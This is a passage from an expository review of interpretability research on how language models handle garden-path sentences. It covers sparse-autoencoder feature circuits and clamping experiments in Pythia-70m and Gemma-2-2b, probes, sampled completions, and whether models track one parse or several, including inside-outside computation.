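The estimate fails when the slope isn't constant. Suppose *m* rises by 0.3 as a feature's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, and the activation in the sentence is 2. The slope at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero, but turning the feature off would lower *m* by 0.3. Marks and colleagues found that the estimate was too small in the earliest layers. To fix this, they averaged the slope over about ten points between 0 and *a*, and Hanna and Mueller did the same. In the example, the average slope is 0.15, and −2 × 0.15 gives the correct effect of −0.3.

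### From scores to a circuit

Features with an estimated effect above 0.1 in either direction become the nodes of a circuit, a partial diagram of how the model gets from the words to the prediction. An edge joins two nodes if the estimated effect passing between them is above 0.001.

Marks and colleagues had already built circuits of this kind for subject-verb agreement. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". Some features in Pythia-70m detected the number of the main subject. Others detected the boundaries of phrases and clauses that modify a noun, and the model used them to carry the number information to the end of the relative clause. Late features then promoted singular or plural verbs. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) also traces circuits from the words of a prompt through sparse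 features to the choice of a singular or plural verb.

The edges are the less certain part of such a diagram. Hanna and Mueller did not test what the edges in their circuits mean, for example whether a later feature needs both of its inputs or only one.

### Seventy-two sentences and two possible next words

Hanna and Mueller studied Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with roughly 2 billion parameters, because both had public autoencoders. They adapted 72 garden-path sentences from an earlier dataset, 24 for each construction, and cut them off before the disambiguating word. For each one, they wrote two unambiguous versions by changing the verb:

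| | Ambiguous opening | Verb allowing only the garden-path reading | Verb allowing only the other reading | Next words compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NP/Z | After the politician signed the bill | rejected | arrived | comma, "was" |
| NP/S | The guitarist knew the song | wrote | said | period, "was" |
| MV/RR | The woman brought the mail | moved | shown | period, "was" |

A comma after "the bill" suggests that the opening clause is over and that "the bill" was its object, while "was" makes "the bill" a subject. The dataset is small and handmade because the method averages each feature's effect at a given position across sentences, which requires all the sentences for a construction to have the same number of tokens, with the same kind of word in each position.

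Pythia-70m responded sensibly to the verbs, giving the garden-path ending a higher probability after verbs like "rejected" and a lower one after verbs like "arrived". With ambiguous openings, the model favoured the comma over "was" in NP/Z sentences, but "was" over the period in NP/S sentences. "Arrived" reduced the preference for the comma to about zero without reversing it. Hanna and Mueller suspect that the openings with "arrived" are unnatural, because a writer would normally put a comma after the verb. When that comma was added, the models favoured the subject reading.

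Comparing only "was" with a period is a narrow way to measure the model's reading. "The guitarist knew the song" can also continue with "well" or "by heart", which fit the object reading as well as a period does, so favouring "was" over a period doesn't quite mean favouring the subject reading. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that the probability of all possible endings would be a better measure, but it is infeasible to compute. In early trials, larger sets of words gave the same results.

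The measure didn't work for MV/RR. After "The woman shown the mail", which allows only the relative-clause reading, Pythia gave both the period and "was" a low probability. Its most probable next word was "to", which doesn't clearly distinguish the readings. Hanna and Mueller therefore left MV/RR out of the main feature analyses.

### From word detectors to clause ends

The search produced circuits of 155 features for NP/S and 65 for NP/Z. Hanna and Mueller labelled all of them by hand, mainly from the ordinary text on which each feature was most active. They had tried using language models as annotators, but the models' labels tended to cover words and meanings and leave out syntactic patterns.

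Most of the features are word detectors in the initial word vectors or the first two layers. Feature 0/8234 (feature 8234 of layer 0), for example, is active only on the word "the". Features for nouns and past-tense verbs appear slightly higher up. The later layers contain features for grammatical roles. In the simplified NP/S circuit, one late group has 14 features for subject nouns and another has 9 for object nouns.

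Three of the later features show what the labels mean:

- **Feature 4/8505** is active on object nouns and on nouns in prepositional phrases, such as "hotel" in "He left the hotel shortly after midnight". It supports the object reading in both constructions. Hanna and Mueller note that its range resembles the accusative case.
- **Feature 3/835** is active on subjects of embedded clauses, such as "complaint" in "determine if a complaint has merit". This is the role of "the song" in the subject reading of "The guitarist knew the song".
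- **Feature 4/14907** is active where a subordinate clause could end, given only the words so far. In "After the politician signed the bill", the clause ends at "bill" on the object reading and at "signed" on the subject reading.

The clause-end feature may represent the available readings more than a choice between them. Hanna and Mueller write that it precisely distinguishes the two readings, but they also describe it as marking every place where the clause could end. In an ambiguous sentence, both "signed" and "bill" are such places.

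The signs of the scores fit the labels, since features for subjects have positive scores and features for objects have negative ones. The search didn't guarantee this match, because it ranked features by their effect regardless of their grammatical role. However, the labels weren't entirely independent of the effects, because the annotators also looked at which next words changed most in probability when they turned a feature off.

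### Turning features on and off

A feature's label and estimated effect are only indirect evidence of what it does. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on models of artificial languages and found that some features tracked a property of the input without affecting the model's computation. Hanna and Mueller tested their features by clamping them, which means fixing their activations at chosen values while the model runs.

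They tried to push Pythia towards whichever reading it normally disfavoured:

| Features | NP/Z, towards the subject reading | NP/S, towards the object reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject detectors, at the final noun | 2.0 | 0 |
| Object detectors, at the final noun | 0 | 2.0 |
| Clause-end detectors | 2.0 at the verb, 0 at the final noun | not used |
| Detectors of verbs that take a clause | not used | 0 |

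In "After the politician signed the bill", the clamped states indicate that the clause ended at "signed" and that "bill" is a subject. After clamping, "was" became more probable than the comma. In the NP/S sentences, the period became more probable than "was". Clamping equal numbers of random features changed neither preference.

Hanna and Mueller repeated the test on a much larger benchmark with 7,952 NP/Z and 7,948 NP/S sentences. Switching the same features again reversed both preferences, and switching random features again had almost no effect. So the features work on many more sentences than the few used to find them.

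### Larger activations in Gemma

For Gemma-2-2b, they used autoencoders with 16,384 features and set the active features to 100 instead of 2.0, because activations in these autoencoders are generally much larger. In NP/Z sentences, the intervention made "was" more probable than the comma, as in Pythia.

In the NP/S case, the intervention clearly suppressed "was", but the result is poor evidence that Gemma adopted the object reading. The probability of a period rose 800-fold, from 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>−3</sup>, while that of "was" fell to 10<sup>−9</sup>. The period became more likely than "was", but together they had less than half a percent of the probability. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that other continuations had probably become more likely than either.

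### Did the switch change the parse?

The random control is a fairly weak comparison. Hanna and Mueller selected the syntactic features, but not the random ones, partly for their effect on the difference between two next words, then measured success by that same difference. Most features are also inactive on any given word, so setting a random one to 0 usually changes nothing. A stricter control would clamp features from the same circuit that have equally large scores but no syntactic label.

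The change is also unusually large. On the ambiguous sentences, the relevant features in Pythia's upper layers had an average activation between 0.27 and 0.41. The intervention sets a whole group of features to 2.0 at once, about five to seven times as high, and such a combination may rarely occur in ordinary text. Hanna and Mueller say that a value of 100 isn't necessarily abnormal for Gemma, but each feature can be within its normal range while the combination is not.

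Another problem is that the clause-end detectors may only detect places where a comma is likely. In both published examples for feature 4/14907, the opening phrase ends just before a comma, so the examples don't rule this out. Turning off such a feature at "bill" would make a comma less likely, and since the comma is the measure of the object reading, the result would look like a change of parse. Longer endings would help distinguish the two, because if clamping moved the model to the subject reading, whole phrases such as "was still unpopular" should become more likely, along with other main verbs.

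These objections apply more to individual features than to the sentences as a whole. The intervention works in both directions, and the labels correctly predict which features to turn on and which to turn off. This would be hard to explain if the features had no connection to the grammatical role of the final noun.

### How much of the prediction the circuits explain

Clamping tests whether features can change a prediction. Faithfulness measures whether a circuit is enough to produce the prediction by itself:

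$$F = \text{average over sentences of } \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m*(*M*) is the score for the full model, *m*(*C*) is the score with everything outside the circuit turned off, and *m*(∅) is the score with all features turned off. For this test, *m* is a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model computes before converting them to probabilities. The ideal value is 1.

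| Model | Construction | Features | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m | NP/S | 155 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-70m | NP/Z | 65 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/S | 179 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/Z | 182 | 0.23 |

None of the circuits comes close to recovering the full model's score, even though the test keeps all the features in the earliest layers switched on. The NP/S circuit in Pythia recovers a fifth of that score. This is normal for a circuit that people can label by hand, since Marks and colleagues report 0.21 for their small agreement circuit, but it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

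The score of 3.48 means that the NP/Z circuit overshoots. Other features in the full model must counteract the ones in the circuit, and Hanna and Mueller suspect that they missed many features that favour the object reading. Part of the excess may also come from averaging ratios. Suppose the full model moves *m* by 1.0 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit moves it by 0.5 and 0.65. The ratios are 0.5 and 6.5, which average 3.5, although the circuit and the full model move *m* by almost the same total amount. A few sentences on which the full model barely differs from the empty circuit can therefore dominate the score.

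Faithfulness gets close to 1 only with many hundreds of features for Pythia and more than a thousand for Gemma. Nobody has labelled circuits of that size for garden-path sentences. The features people can name are among the most influential, but the model's preference also depends on many weaker ones.

Some influential features were uninterpretable. They were active seemingly at random or on almost all text, and Hanna and Mueller left them out of the analysis. Others had no obvious connection to the ambiguity. A feature that detects "the" affects which reading the model prefers, although "the" fits both readings equally well. Hanna and Mueller take such cases as evidence that the model combines syntax with irrelevant heuristics.

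A more charitable explanation for the word detectors is that the syntactic computation depends on them, even if the words themselves don't favour either reading. Turning off the feature for "the", for example, can have a large effect because it removes information that later layers may need to recognise a noun phrase at all. Telling these possibilities apart would require testing the edges between early and late features.

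### Structure that unfolds over several words

Even a complete circuit can contain only what its autoencoders find. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that standard sparse autoencoders are badly suited to structure that develops over a sequence. (Mueller is also an author of that paper.) The training objective adds up a separate cost for each word. In Bayesian terms, this amounts to assuming that the features *z*<sub>t</sub> at different words are independent:

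$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_t P(z_t)$$

It also amounts to assuming that the number of active features follows the same distribution at every position. The hidden states of real models fit neither assumption. Lubana and colleagues found that up to 80% of the variance in a state could be reconstructed from the states of the previous 500 tokens, and that states occupied more dimensions later in a text.

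They propose an alternative called temporal feature analysis, which splits each state into two parts:

$$x_t = D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

An attention layer computes the predictable part, *z*<sub>p,t</sub>, from earlier states. The novel part, *z*<sub>n,t</sub>, is a sparse code for what remains. Only the novel part has to satisfy the independence assumption.

Their garden-path test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and 50 sentences written by GPT-5, each paired with an unambiguous control. For example, "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, was paired with "The sailors man the boat". They divided each sentence into subject phrase, verb and object phrase, then compared the average codes for each part. They reasoned that a code reflecting the valid parse should connect the verb more closely to the object phrase than to the subject phrase, with similar values in both versions. Only the predictable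 part did this. In the examples shown, it grouped "man" according to the correct reading, while standard autoencoder codes followed the misleading one.

The test doesn't show that the predictable part contains a parse. Replacing "old" with "sailors" changes a word as well as the ambiguity, so a code that is sensitive to individual words should change regardless of what it represents about syntax. The predictable part is also built from earlier states, and neighbouring words late in a sentence share most of their earlier words. That overlap alone could make "man" resemble "the boat" more than "The old" in both versions, so a slowly changing code that ignored grammar could pass the test.

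Lubana and colleagues judged the garden-path codes only by their similarity and did not intervene on them. Their intervention experiment used random walks on a graph of words. Replacing the predictable part changed the model's predictions as expected for four of nine targets. They say claims about mechanism will require more interventions during generation.

Their theoretical point still matters for Hanna and Mueller's circuits. A standard autoencoder can use context, because the model's state at "bill" already contains information from earlier words, and features such as the object detector depend on it. But a fact that stays true over many words, such as being inside the clause that "After" opened, may not get a feature of its own. If the autoencoder splits it into many weak features, a search for strong individual effects will miss it. This would help explain why faithful circuits need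 hundreds of features, though ordinary redundancy would too.

It is still an open question whether standard autoencoders find the right units. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) calls their efficacy debated and compares features with known combinations of word and position, such as "actor" as a subject. Standard autoencoders matched these combinations less well than autoencoders trained with the correct answers. This is unsurprising, but it shows that training for sparsity alone doesn't guarantee features that match grammatical roles.

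### Clamping compared with gradient edits

The experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia both changed the states of words that the model had already read, before any disambiguating word, but they did so in different ways:

| | Gradient edit | Clamping sparse features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | a parser's actions, from a treebank | the model's preference between two next words |
| What changes | the whole state, along the probe's gradient | labelled features at the verb and the final noun |
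| Measure of success | surprisal of whole endings | probability of two single words |
| Random changes as a control | none reported | no effect on the preferred reading |

A gradient edit assumes that the parser's actions describe a distinction the model makes, and it can miss a copy of the information that the probe doesn't read. Clamping needs no parser, but it assumes that two words can stand for two readings, that the autoencoder has found suitable features, and that people have labelled them correctly. Clamping also misses anything in the unexplained part ε and anything spread over features too weak to pass the threshold.

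The probe's result is more independent, because its gradient never uses the language model's predictions, whereas the features in a circuit are chosen for their effect on the prediction. But clamping features makes it much clearer what has changed, because an object detector at "bill" has a label and examples that others can check.

Clamping reversed the preferred reading, while the gradient edits had small absolute effects. Comparing the sizes of these effects is not fair, because clamping held the features at several times their usual activation.

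Both methods can make the subject reading of an NP/Z sentence more likely, and an MLP action probe on Pythia relies on many of the same features as the model's own predictions. The results match less well on where in the network this happens. The strongest gradient edit was at layer 2 of GPT-2's twelve layers, but in Pythia's six layers, the recognisably syntactic features are in the upper half and the early features mostly detect words. If GPT-2 is arranged similarly, the layer 2 edit probably worked at least partly by changing information about individual words, which later layers then used to compute the reading.

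## Does the model keep one parse or several?

Clamping features can push a model towards either reading of an ambiguous opening. That doesn't show whether the model represented both readings before anyone intervened, as a parallel parser would. "Several parses" can also mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The model's output leaves room for both readings. | Endings that fit each reading get more probability than they would after an opening that rules that reading out. |
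| Researchers can decode both readings from the hidden states. | A probe or a set of features detects both readings in the same sentence, but only one if the sentence is unambiguous. |
| The model carries two whole structures, and each affects its predictions. | The parts of each structure change together, and removing one structure affects only the predictions that depend on it. |

A model that only counted word sequences could still give some probability to next words that fit each reading. A model could also store a weight for each possible arc without assembling the arcs into two structures. Only a model that keeps complete alternative structures side by side is a parallel parser.

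### A hundred endings for each opening

Having a model finish a sentence is a simple way to find out which readings its output allows. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, did this with GPT-2 and an LSTM trained on Wikipedia. They took 20 NP/S and 20 NP/Z sentences from Grodner and colleagues' reading experiments, cut them off after the ambiguous noun, and drew 100 completions of each opening from each model.

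A completion usually shows how the sentence was read. GPT-2 continued "The scientist proved the theory" with "through two experiments", which makes "the theory" an object, and also with "was correct", which makes it a subject. Aina and Linzen used a dependency parser to label the noun as object or subject in every completion, and added a rule to correct the parser's most common mistake. In a sample that linguists checked, the labels were right for 99% of NP/S completions and 95% of NP/Z completions.

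The share of completions with the subject reading gives an estimate of its probability:

| Ambiguous opening | GPT-2 | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NP/S | .27 | .19 |
| NP/Z | .03 | .04 |

For NP/S openings, the completions included both readings. The share of each varied a lot between openings, and some openings even favoured the subject reading. When the opening contained "that", which rules out the object reading, nearly all completions had the subject reading, so the mixture isn't just noise from the method. Aina and Linzen found even more uncertainty with words that can be a noun or a verb, such as "suit" in "Mary thinks that the pants suit". The verb reading had an average probability of about .4, again with large differences between openings.

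GPT-2 computes the same hidden states for a given opening every time, and the only random step is when the sampling procedure draws a word from the output probabilities. All 100 completions therefore start from the same hidden states, and those states must allow both kinds of ending. A serial parser that picks its analysis at random can look parallel in averaged human data, but such a random choice can't explain GPT-2's mix of endings.

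However, the completions reveal little about how the states do this. Once the procedure draws "was", that word becomes part of the input, and the rest of the sentence has to continue with "the theory" as a subject. The share of subject completions therefore mostly measures how much probability the model gave to words like "was", which is why it agrees well with surprisal. Across the NP/S openings, a larger share went with a smaller garden-path effect, with rank correlations of −.70 for GPT-2 and −.81 for the LSTM. Aina and Linzen conclude that the models track several analyses at once, but their experiment tests only the output.

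The NP/Z result is harder to interpret. A share of .03, about 60 of GPT-2's 2,000 completions, is smaller than the labelling method's error rate of about 5%, though most of those errors are on completions that the linguists found unclear. Aina and Linzen also included no openings like "After the politician rejected the bill", which rule out the subject reading, so it isn't clear how many subject completions their method would report when there should be none.

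Still, a weight near .03 is plausible. If the disambiguating word rules out all but the subject reading, a weight of .03 implies a garden-path effect of −log<sub>2</sub>(.03), or about 5.1 bits. Baitalik and Datta reported an effect of 5.86 for GPT-2 on other NP/Z sentences, which implies a weight of about .02 if their unit is bits. A fully parallel parser would also give an unlikely reading a low weight, so a weight this low would not be evidence for serial parsing.

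The sampling method affects the result too. Sampling only from the most probable words that together make up 60% of the probability lowers GPT-2's share of subject completions for NP/S from .27 to .22. Text generated this way therefore makes a model look more committed to the object reading than it is under its full output distribution.

### Features for both readings

To look for both readings inside Pythia-70m, Hanna and Mueller ran it on their ambiguous openings and recorded the activations of the labelled features in layers 3 to 5. By their definition, the model keeps one reading if an opening activates only features for that reading, and several if it activates features for more than one.

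In both NP/Z and NP/S sentences, the object-reading features and the subject-reading features had average activations between 0.27 and 0.41, and more than half of each kind were active. Hanna and Mueller take this as evidence that the model represents both readings explicitly, since a sparse feature is inactive on almost all inputs.

The model must activate both object and subject features in at least some sentences, because the average share of active features is above 50% for each kind. If it activated only one kind per sentence, the two shares would add up to at most 100% in every sentence, and so would their averages. The percentages don't show how often both kinds are active. Both averages could be 55% even if the model activated every feature of both kinds in only one sentence in ten and made a firm choice in the rest, activating every feature of one kind and none of the other.

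How Hanna and Mueller selected the features also makes this result less surprising. They searched for features on the same ambiguous openings, and turning off a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so every feature they found must be active in at least some of those openings. New sentences would be a stricter test.

Hanna and Mueller report activations only for the ambiguous openings. The most useful comparison would be with unambiguous ones. If the subject features were just as active after "rejected the bill", which allows only the object reading, their activity after "signed the bill" would have little to do with the ambiguity. This is a real possibility, because some of the features are active in a wide range of contexts. The object detector 4/8505, for example, is also active on nouns in prepositional phrases.

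The signs of the features' scores are better evidence that both readings matter. The circuits contain features that support each reading, and Hanna and Mueller estimated their effects starting from normal activations, without forcing any feature to an unusually high value. So features for both readings influence the prediction, at least on average across sentences. But the scores don't show whether these separate features belong to two complete parses.

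A model might also represent neither reading yet. A single incomplete structure, such as the stack [ROOT, left, party], can fit both readings. A code can therefore reflect the ambiguity without storing all valid parses together until the words that settle the structure arrive, contrary to what Lubana and colleagues argue. In Pythia, subject and object detectors are both active, but this is evidence against a completely undecided state only if those detectors respond to the noun's role in the sentence.

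### When a probe is undecided

Hanna and Mueller's other test used the MLP action probe, which favoured the object arc (from the verb to the noun) in NP/Z openings and GEN in NP/S openings. Both actions had moderate probability at every layer except the last. Hanna and Mueller take this as further evidence that the model holds both readings.

The fact that both probabilities were above zero is not evidence by itself, because the last step of the probe's calculation, a softmax, never outputs exactly zero. Even impossible actions get some probability. Language models use the same function to predict the next word. The useful measure is how much more probability a reading gets than it would in a sentence that excludes it. In Hanna and Mueller's own control, the probe usually gave some probability to the excluded reading too, so only part of the probability in the ambiguous openings can count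 as evidence.

The averages are a bigger problem here than they were for the features. In an invented example, one probe gives the object arc a probability of .70 in every sentence, while another gives it .99 in 70% of the sentences and .01 in the rest. Both average about .70, but the first has much more uncertainty within each sentence, with an average entropy of .88 bits compared with .08 for the second. Hanna and Mueller show probabilities averaged over sentences, which can't distinguish these cases. Aina and Linzen's estimates don't have this problem, because each one comes from a single opening.

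The probability of GEN also likely overstates support for the subject reading, because the parser needs GEN before a modifier of an object too.

A probe can also be undecided because the hidden states contain no parse. If they indicated only that the verb is "signed", a probe could at best estimate how often such verbs take an object in the treebank. It would then give a moderate probability to both actions, just as it would if the hidden states held two weighted parses. One way to separate these explanations is to keep the verb and noun the same and change what comes before them. In "The politician signed the bill", the noun has to be an object, whereas "After the politician signed the bill" leaves its role open. A probe that relied only on the verb and noun would give the same answer for both.

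Probe results are easier to interpret when researchers know the correct weight for each alternative. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes transformers trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The tokens alone don't reveal which state the process is in, but an ideal observer can calculate a probability for each state after every token. A linear map from the transformer's activations closely reproduced the pattern of these probabilities. A transformer can therefore learn to represent weighted alternatives just by predicting tokens. Garden-path sentences have no known correct weights to compare a probe's output with.

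### Two ambiguities and four parses

Even a probe that recovered the correct weight for every arc wouldn't show that the model keeps whole parses. Arc weights and whole parses differ when a sentence has two independent ambiguities, as in "The guard saw the man with the telescope and heard the rumour". The telescope can belong with "saw", as the instrument, or with "man". "The rumour" can be the object of "heard" or the subject of a clause such as "the rumour was false". These choices give four parses.

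Suppose the telescope goes with "saw" with probability .6, and "the rumour" is an object with probability .9. If the choices are independent, the weights of the whole parses are products:

| | "The rumour" is an object (.9) | "The rumour" is a subject (.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telescope with "saw" (.6) | .54 | .06 |
| Telescope with "man" (.4) | .36 | .04 |

A model that tracks whole parses needs the four weights in the table, or three if it relies on their summing to 1, while a model that tracks each choice separately needs only two numbers, .6 and .9. With ten independent two-way ambiguities, there are 1,024 parses but only ten choices.

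Both models make the same predictions. If "was" has a probability of .2 when "the rumour" is a subject and 0 otherwise, summing over the whole parses gives (.06 + .04) × .2 = .02, and using only the separate choice gives .1 × .2 = .02. A probe that looks at one arc at a time can't tell the models apart either.

They differ only if the choices depend on each other. Suppose something earlier in the story changes the four weights to .60 and 0 in the top row, and .30 and .10 in the bottom row. The separate probabilities are still .6 and .9. But if the next word is "was", only the parse with weight .10 remains possible, so the telescope must go with "man". A model that kept only the separate probabilities would still give a probability of .6 to the telescope going with "saw".

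This kind of dependence is central to a garden path, because "the party" can't be both the object of "left" and the subject of "went". If a model stores an object probability of .95 and a subject probability of .05 as if they were independent, it implicitly gives .95 × .05, or nearly 5%, to the impossible case in which both are true. Subject and object detectors could both be active in such a model with nothing to mark them as alternatives. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that it is unclear whether language models have mechanisms that recognise mutually exclusive readings or decide between them.

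There is some evidence that transformers tend to track choices separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small GPT-2-style models on sequences from five hidden processes running at once. Each token combined one output from each process, but nothing in the data marked the parts. Tracking the five processes separately takes 10 dimensions, two for each, while a joint representation of every combination of their states takes 3<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 242.

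When the processes were independent, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained model's hidden states. A joint representation would have needed 135. The models strongly tended to learn the compact representation, even when they were wide enough for the joint one.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so the probabilities for the five processes become correlated, and tracking them separately loses information. The models still compressed their states to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When there was more noise, they expanded into extra dimensions later in training, and their predictions improved.

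If language models do the same, they may hold a weight for each possible attachment without listing whole parses. But the hidden processes in this experiment ran side by side throughout each short sequence. In real sentences, ambiguities appear and disappear, and one ambiguity may exist only under a particular reading of another, so the preference may not apply there.

An intervention shows that a model carries whole structures only if changing one part of a parse makes the other parts change to match. For example, if Pythia keeps a connected parse, activating its clause-end feature at "signed" should also make it start to treat "the bill" as a subject. Hanna and Mueller's NP/Z intervention doesn't test this, because they set the clause-end, subject and object features together.

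### Why averaging over parses gives the best predictions

There is a theoretical reason to expect some form of parallelism. Timkey and colleagues point out that the weighted sum over parses that describes a fully parallel parser also gives the most accurate next-word probability. Language models learn by reducing their average surprisal, which rises when they reserve too little probability for an unlikely reading.

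Suppose the subject reading is correct 1/16 of the time and the two readings never lead to the same next word. A model that gives the subject reading a weight of only 1/1024 has a higher average surprisal at that point than one with the correct weight. The increase is

$$\frac{1}{16}\log_2\frac{1/16}{1/1024} + \frac{15}{16}\log_2\frac{15/16}{1023/1024} \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

If the model gave no weight to the subject reading and zero probability to the words that fit it, the average surprisal would be infinite, because those words sometimes occur. Training therefore discourages complete commitment to one reading.

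This argument supports the claim that a good model's output allows for both readings. It doesn't require the model to store the parses, because a function can produce the right average without computing its terms one by one. Timkey and colleagues say that the averaging may be implicit. They cite Aina and Linzen, Eisape and colleagues, and Hanna and Mueller as evidence that language models can maintain several parses, but say that how many they maintain is poorly understood. GPT-2 has no setting for this number, so they studied it in explicit grammars with an adjustable beam.

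Arithmetic provides one way to average over parses without listing them. If *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are the weights of the two telescope attachments, and *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> those of the two roles for "the rumour", then

$$a_1b_1 + a_1b_2 + a_2b_1 + a_2b_2 = (a_1 + a_2)(b_1 + b_2)$$

The left-hand side adds up four whole parses. The right-hand side adds up the alternatives for each phrase and then combines the totals, without ever forming a whole parse.

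The inside-outside algorithm applies this idea to an entire grammar. Its inside pass works upwards from the words. For every stretch of the sentence and every grammatical symbol, it computes the total probability that the symbol produces those words. For rules that split a symbol *z* into two parts, *a* and *b*, the calculation is

$$M_z(\text{span}) = \sum_{z \to ab} \; \sum_{\text{splits}} P(z \to ab) \, M_a(\text{left part}) \, M_b(\text{right part})$$

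The outside pass works down from the top of the tree. For each stretch of words and each grammar symbol, it computes the probability of all the words around that stretch. This lowers the weight of phrases that look possible on their own but don't fit the rest of the sentence. Multiplying the inside and outside values gives a phrase's total weight across all parses. For a context-free grammar, in which each phrase expands independently of its surroundings, the algorithm gives the best possible prediction of a missing word.

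An inside-outside computation therefore tracks several parses in parallel without listing each whole parse. Unlike a model that stores a separate probability for each choice, it also handles dependence between choices correctly, as long as the grammar can express that dependence.

### Grammars with a known right answer

Researchers can check whether transformers learn such a computation by training them on artificial grammars. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-style models can learn grammars whose sentences are locally ambiguous and several hundred tokens long. The models' hidden states captured the grammatical structure, and their attention passed information between positions in a pattern resembling an algorithm of this type. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) gives an exact construction for parsing with a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly.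 It argues from earlier probing results that trained transformers also appear to parse in parallel.

A parser can be called "parallel" because it carries out many steps at the same time or because it maintains several analyses. It can do either without the other. To avoid confusing the two, Timkey and colleagues call the number of analyses "multiplicity."

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) tracks how this computation develops during training. Each grammar had three levels of rules and eight symbols per level, and every symbol split into two or three symbols on the level below. A sentence had 8 to 27 tokens, and its tree could have any of 1,872 shapes. GPT-2-style transformers read all but the last token of each sentence and had to predict that token.

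The ambiguity comes from overlapping rules. If a sentence ends in *a b c*, one rule may have produced all three tokens, or a rule may have produced only *b c*, with *a* ending the previous phrase. The last few tokens alone often don't determine which, but the rest of the sentence does.

Because Parley chose the rules at random from a fixed set, it is possible to calculate how well a model can predict the last token if it knows only part of the grammar. With the settings used in the experiments, Parley's formulas give the following values for sentences in which every symbol splits into three:

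| What the model can use | Average surprisal (nats) | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.08 | 8 |
| The two preceding tokens, without knowing which type of rule applies | 1.21 | 3.4 |
| The same two tokens, with the right type of rule | 0.69 | 2 |
| The two lowest levels of rules | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| All three levels | 0.26 | 1.3 |

During training, the transformers' average surprisal fell in stages and levelled off close to the calculated values. The six- and twelve-layer models eventually reached the optimum for the full grammar on test sentences with only three-way splits. That tree shape made up about 1 in 8,000 training sentences, so memorising common shapes can't explain this result.

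Parley then used linear probes to look for the tree's hidden symbols. The symbols needed for each new stage of learning appeared at the same time as that stage. In the fully trained models, the probes could read the highest of the three symbols tested from the middle layer onwards. Other probes, trained to predict the last token, improved gradually over the second half of the layers. Parley interprets this as the first half of the network building up the structure (an inside pass) and the second half using it to refine the prediction (an outside pass).

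Comparing fixed and variable tree shapes supports this interpretation. When every training sentence had the same tree shape, a three-layer transformer was enough, and each layer made the prediction optimal for one more level of rules. When the shapes varied, three-layer transformers never reached the optimum, even when Parley made them wider and trained them for much longer. Working out the tree's shape evidently takes more computation.

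But the experiment doesn't show that the transformers maintain several parses. Parley set the proportion of possible symbol combinations that are grammatical to one quarter. At this level, sentences have local ambiguity, but a complete sentence almost always has only one tree. Averaging over one tree just gives that tree, so a model that found the right parse and discarded everything else would also reach the optimum. A grammar with more overlap, where complete sentences have several possible trees, would be a better test of averaging.

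A related limitation is that the probes were trained only to detect the correct symbols. An inside pass should also compute weights for phrases that fit locally but turn out to be wrong, and an outside pass should then reduce their influence. More direct evidence for the algorithm would come from finding these rejected phrases in the earlier layers and showing that the prediction changes as expected when their weights are changed. Parley didn't intervene on the hidden states.

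These results only partly carry over to natural language. They show that an architecture like GPT-2's can learn to resolve local ambiguities from a distant context, without labels for the structure. But Parley's models predicted only the last token, after reading everything else. A language model has to predict what follows "Even though the band left the party" while both readings are still possible.

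Natural language also has a far larger vocabulary, and its ambiguities depend on meaning as well as grammar. Parley says that inside-outside computation clearly doesn't account for all of language processing. The layers may also divide the work differently. Parley notes a resemblance to language models, whose early layers tend to handle local information and later layers refine the output. But when Someya and colleagues probed GPT-2, they found small and large structures developing at similar depths, which doesn't look like a clear upward pass through the tree.

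## What happens to a parse that later words rule out

In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the word "ran" rules out the reading in which "the deer" is the object of "hunted". By then a language model has already computed the hidden states of "the deer". These states are the same as in "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the man does hunt the deer, because the two sentences are identical through the word "deer". The states of "ran" and later words can represent the deer as a subject, but they don't replace the earlier states.

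When the model processes later text, such as a question or another sentence, it can use either set of states. The architecture doesn't determine which set matters more, so researchers have had to measure it.

### Misreadings that outlast the sentence

The simplest test is to ask the model what happened. Li, Feng and colleagues (*Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, 2024) showed four models 24 sentences like the one about the deer, in five pieces, and asked a question such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" after each piece. The sentences came from Christianson et al., whose human readers wrongly answered "yes" about 60% of the time. All four models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, still favoured "yes" after the disambiguating verb. When a comma followed "hunted", only LLaMA-2 switched to "no".

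Li and colleagues also used a structural probe to read trees from GPT-2. The tree had shifted to the correct attachment by the end of only 4 of the 24 sentences, or 12 when the sentences included the comma. The switch that Eisape and colleagues saw in the band sentence therefore seems uncommon, at least when a phrase like "that was brown and graceful" separates the noun from its verb. But structural probes recover distant links badly, so some of these failures may be errors by the probe rather than by GPT-2.

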